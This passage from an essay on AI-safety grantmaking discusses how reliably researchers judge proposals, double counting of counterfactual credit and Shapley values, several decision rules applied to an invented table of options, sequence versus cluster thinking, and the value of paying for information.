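The 77% estimate is for 92 pairs that Baig and colleagues filtered further, keeping a pair only if a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Different people had often scored the two proposals in a pair, so the team estimated agreement by combining scores from different researchers. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, they found 83% agreement. These are good results, but they only cover pairs where a researcher already thought the answer was clear.

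We can translate agreement into the terms of the shrinkage formula. Suppose each score is a proposal's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. Two researchers will then agree on the better of two proposals with probability

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\right).$$

When the error is as large as the true spread, as it was for the direct project, the expected agreement is 67%, almost exactly what the confident researchers reached after discussion. Agreement of 53% implies an error about three times the true spread. With an error of 3 instead of 1, the direct estimate of 2 shrinks to 0.2, below the 0.38 for the indirect project.

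A funder who relies on one researcher's first impression of a proposal may know no more about its direct effect than about a course's indirect effect. The usual reason for discounting indirect effects more heavily is that their estimates are noisier, but a funder needs evidence that this is true of the particular projects being compared.

Real funders may do better than this. Baig and colleagues had already filtered the AI's proposals for quality, so those left may have been hard to tell apart. Real applications probably differ more, and they come with a track record. But researchers can agree because they share a mistake, and people in the safety community have similar training and friends, so they probably share quite a few. The researchers in the study were also judging the quality of proposals, and even perfect agreement about quality wouldn't show how much the better proposal would reduce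 the risk.

Some of the disagreement looks easy to fix. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. A funder could resolve much of this by having two people read each application and talk for half an hour. The harder disagreements, which would take experiments to settle, were about how the world works, such as whether a technique would generalise (23%), and about how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success (21%).

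### Three claims to one career

Before anyone can shrink an estimate of indirect effects, they have to count the effects properly, and several organisations may be counting the same ones. Suppose a student becomes a safety researcher after a funder pays their living costs, a course teaches them the basics and a mentor supervises their first project. If any one of the three had been missing, the student would have become an accountant. The funder, the course and the mentor can each truthfully say that the field would have one researcher fewer without them. Adding up the figures in their annual reports would therefore give three additional researchers, when the field gained only one.

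As *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* explains, each person's counterfactual impact compares the actual world with one in which that person alone did nothing, while the group's impact compares it with one in which none of them acted. The individual impacts therefore needn't add up to the group's, even if nobody has made a mistake.

The mistake is to use such figures to work out what more researchers would cost. If each of the three spent $20,000, each can report a cost of $20,000 per researcher, but the next researcher will cost $60,000. The multipliers that programmes report can be too high for the same reason.

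One remedy is the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing joint credit into shares that always add up to the total. Each contributor's share is the amount they add when they arrive, averaged over all the orders in which the contributors could arrive one at a time. The funder, the course and the mentor can arrive in six orders. The student becomes a researcher only when the last of the three arrives, and each is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

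*Shapley values* (2019) argues that people should use this number to choose what to do as well as to share credit. Suppose the student's career is worth 12 units, and that the funder, the course and the mentor could each produce 5 units by doing something else alone. Each sees that its participation is worth 12, so all three take part and produce 12 units together, when they would have produced 15 separately. If they had compared their Shapley shares of 4 with the 5 units available elsewhere, they would have chosen to work separately.

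This works only while all three can still change their plans. If the course has already admitted the student and the mentor has set aside the time, neither can get those resources back. The funder's grant now makes the difference between 12 units and none. If the funder still compared its share of 4 with 5, it would withdraw and waste what the other two had put in. A decision about the next grant should depend on what will happen with and without it, given what other people have already done or are likely to do.

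The two numbers also differ when someone is replaceable. If a second mentor was equally willing, neither mentor was necessary, so each had a counterfactual impact of zero. The Shapley rule gives each mentor a twelfth of the credit and the funder and the course five twelfths each. A mentor deciding how to spend next summer should pay attention to the zero and find a student who has nobody else. (If both mentors reason this way without talking to each other, the student ends up with neither.)

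Shapley shares also depend on who counts as a single contributor. *Shapley values* gives the example of a charity that reminds parents to vaccinate their children. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the Indian government counts as one contributor, but only about 45,000 if ten government agencies count separately. A course could increase its share of the credit by counting its funders as one contributor and its own staff as five. That makes the rule a poor basis for competition between organisations, though it is still better than letting each of them claim full credit.

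### Five rules for three options

Even with careful estimates, a funder needs a rule for choosing. We again consider the million dollars, assuming that the funder has already shrunk its estimates and removed any double counting. The numbers in this table are invented and represent units of risk reduction. The totals include both direct and indirect effects.

| Option | Direct effect | Total if indirect effects go well (30%) | Total if they are middling (40%) | Total if they go badly (30%) | Expected total |
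|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for deception | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Course for researchers | 0 | 12 | 4 | −2 | 4.6 |
| Campaign for a law | 2 | 40 | 2 | −20 | 6.8 |

A funder who maximises the *expected total* chooses the campaign. This rule uses all the information and is hard to fault if the probabilities are right, but the result is very sensitive to them. If five percentage points move from "well" to "badly", the campaign's expected total falls to 3.8 and the course's to 3.9. If ten points move, the campaign's falls to 0.8, less than either alternative. Nobody can estimate the chance of a political backlash to within five points. For people with imprecise credences, who use a range of probabilities instead of one, the campaign is neither better nor worse than the others.

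The same people can still compare the other two, despite their uncertainty about indirect effects. If "middling" stays at 40%, the course is better than the test whenever the probability of "well" is above about 17%. Someone who puts that probability between 20% and 30% should therefore prefer the course, even though it has no direct effect.

A *minimum direct effect* is the rule closest to a strict reading of MathiasKB's advice. If the funder requires at least one unit, it rejects the course and keeps the test and the campaign. It therefore rejects an option that would do at most two units of harm and keeps one that could do 20. If it then compares the remaining options by expected total, it chooses the campaign. Raising the minimum to three leaves only the test, but almost no indirect work would be funded at that level. The minimum is useful mainly when a funder distrusts its own estimates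 of indirect effects so much that it would rather ignore them.

A *limit on plausible harm* addresses the danger more directly. If the funder refuses anything that might do more than five units of harm, it rejects the campaign and picks the course as the better of the other two. This seems sensible for projects that could start a political fight or speed up AI. But it is hard to decide what counts as plausible, since an inventive critic can describe a disaster that follows from almost anything. Splitting a project among several funders can also defeat the rule. If ten funders each pay for a tenth of the campaign, each risks only two units of harm and stays within the limit, but together they fund the campaign that the rule was supposed to prevent. To avoid this, funders would have to apply the limit to the whole project and tell each other what they are supporting.

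*Robust satisficing* means choosing the option that is good enough under the widest range of assumptions, instead of the one that is best under a single set. If two units is good enough, the test meets that standard in all three cases, while the other options fall short when things go badly. A funder who has no idea how likely each case is might find this rule attractive. But the result depends on the standard. If good enough means four units, the test meets it only when indirect effects go well, and the course meets it in two of the three cases. Someone who thinks the world needs a very large reduction in risk might set the standard at 15, which only the campaign has any chance of meeting. The rule doesn't supply a standard, and people who want a particular answer can usually find a standard that produces it.

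The remaining rule is to hold a *divided portfolio*. If the funder splits the money equally and each option's effects shrink in proportion, the expected total is 4.8, which is worse than spending everything on the campaign. Splitting reduces the worst loss from 20 units to about seven, but as one critic of the portfolio argument pointed out, someone who only wants to make a catastrophe less likely has no reason to accept a lower expected total in exchange for less variation.

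The answer changes if each extra dollar does less good than the last. Suppose effects grow with the square root of the money, so that a third of the budget achieves 58% of the full effect. An equal split then has an expected total of 8.3, better than any single option. The best split gives about 61% to the campaign, 28% to the course and 12% to the test, and has an expected total of 8.7. Large funders often face diminishing returns like these, because even a good course can't usefully spend unlimited money. An individual choosing a job usually doesn't, since three part-time jobs on different approaches would probably add up to less than one full-time job.

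### Letting several arguments vote

All five rules work from one table, which might leave out something important. Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) distinguishes two ways of using such a table. *Sequence thinking* means building a single model of the decision, filling in the best guess for every quantity and accepting the result. *Cluster thinking* means looking at the decision from several perspectives, working out which option looks best from each, and limiting the weight of any perspective that is very uncertain, however large the numbers in it.

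A crude version of cluster thinking might rank the three options by expected total, direct effect and worst case, then add up the ranks. The test comes third, first and first, for a total of five. The campaign scores six and the course seven, so the test wins with the lowest score. If the funder came to believe that the campaign's best case was worth 40,000 units instead of 40, its expected total would rise to almost 12,000, which would outweigh every other consideration under sequence thinking. Under cluster thinking, the campaign already ranked first on expected total, so its score would stay at six and the test would still win.

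Whether that is a strength or a weakness depends on where the 40,000 came from. Karnofsky thinks it is usually a strength, because long chains of reasoning are easy to get wrong. His example is an argument by the economist Robin Hanson for having one's body frozen after death. The argument relies on ten propositions, each of which Hanson thought was 50–80% likely. If one of them has only a one in 100,000 chance of being true, the conclusion is too optimistic by a factor of at least 50,000. The case for taking a junior government post can easily have as many steps.

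Karnofsky also has a reason specific to indirect effects. He expects most of a donation's impact to come from things nobody thought of, including flow-through effects. A model can't include these, but he thinks other evidence often indicates whether they will be good or bad. For example, he finds that expert opinion tends to reflect arguments he hasn't heard yet, and that breaking ordinary moral rules often has bad consequences that nobody foresaw.

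This is plausible, but less so for AI than for most causes. Expert opinion and past experience are most informative about situations that have come up before. People disagree about whether superhuman AI has any useful precedent, and a funder in 2010 who deferred to most experts would have ignored the subject. Karnofsky admits he was slow to take several important ideas seriously, including the views of people worried about global catastrophes, because he underestimated how much work had gone into them.

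Cluster thinking is also easy to manipulate. The test won because two of the three perspectives happened to favour caution. If the funder had added a fourth, such as which kind of work leaders say the field is short of, the campaign could have tied or won. Sequence thinking at least makes people write down the assumption that drives the result, so others can challenge it. Karnofsky values it for this reason and thinks the world needs more of it. He uses it to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

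In the discussion of Karnofsky's earlier essay, Amodei interpreted him as saying that maximising expected value may be the right goal, but that explicit calculations usually mislead because they are too hard to do well, and that heuristics and intuition tend to be more reliable. Amodei thought people shouldn't dismiss this objection as a mere technical point. The objection is more persuasive from someone who gets frequent feedback on their intuitions. A grantmaker who has watched 50 projects succeed or fail may have learned something that isn't in any table, but few people have that experience with the long-run effects of a campaign or a career.

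### Paying to find out

When the choice depends on one uncertain number, a funder can also pay to learn more about that number. In the invented example, it is the chance that indirect effects go well. Suppose the funder thinks this chance is equally likely to be 20% or 30%. Without further information, the best option is the course, with an expected total of 3.9. If the funder could find out which figure is right, it would choose the course at 20% and the campaign at 30%, which raises the expected total to 5.0. If effects shrink in proportion to the money, a study that settled the question would be worth up to about $220,000 of the $1 million.

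No study would settle it completely, so the real limit is lower. A study also helps only if the answer arrives in time. Wiblin (2016) suggests looking for signposts, which are things people can measure soon that reliably indicate whether the future is getting more promising. He compares this to chess, where a good player rarely works out every move to checkmate and instead looks at who controls the board.

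Chess players know that controlling the board helps because people have played millions of games to the end. AI safety has no completed cases to learn from, so each signpost needs its own justification. The funder could judge the course by whether employers chose its graduates over other good candidates and still rate their work highly two years later, which is a better signpost than the number of graduates. It could start the campaign in one state and watch whether opponents organise, whether support splits by party, and whether the resulting bill still requires anything difficult. That would cost much less than a national campaign, and if it went badly, the funder would still have most of its money for the course.
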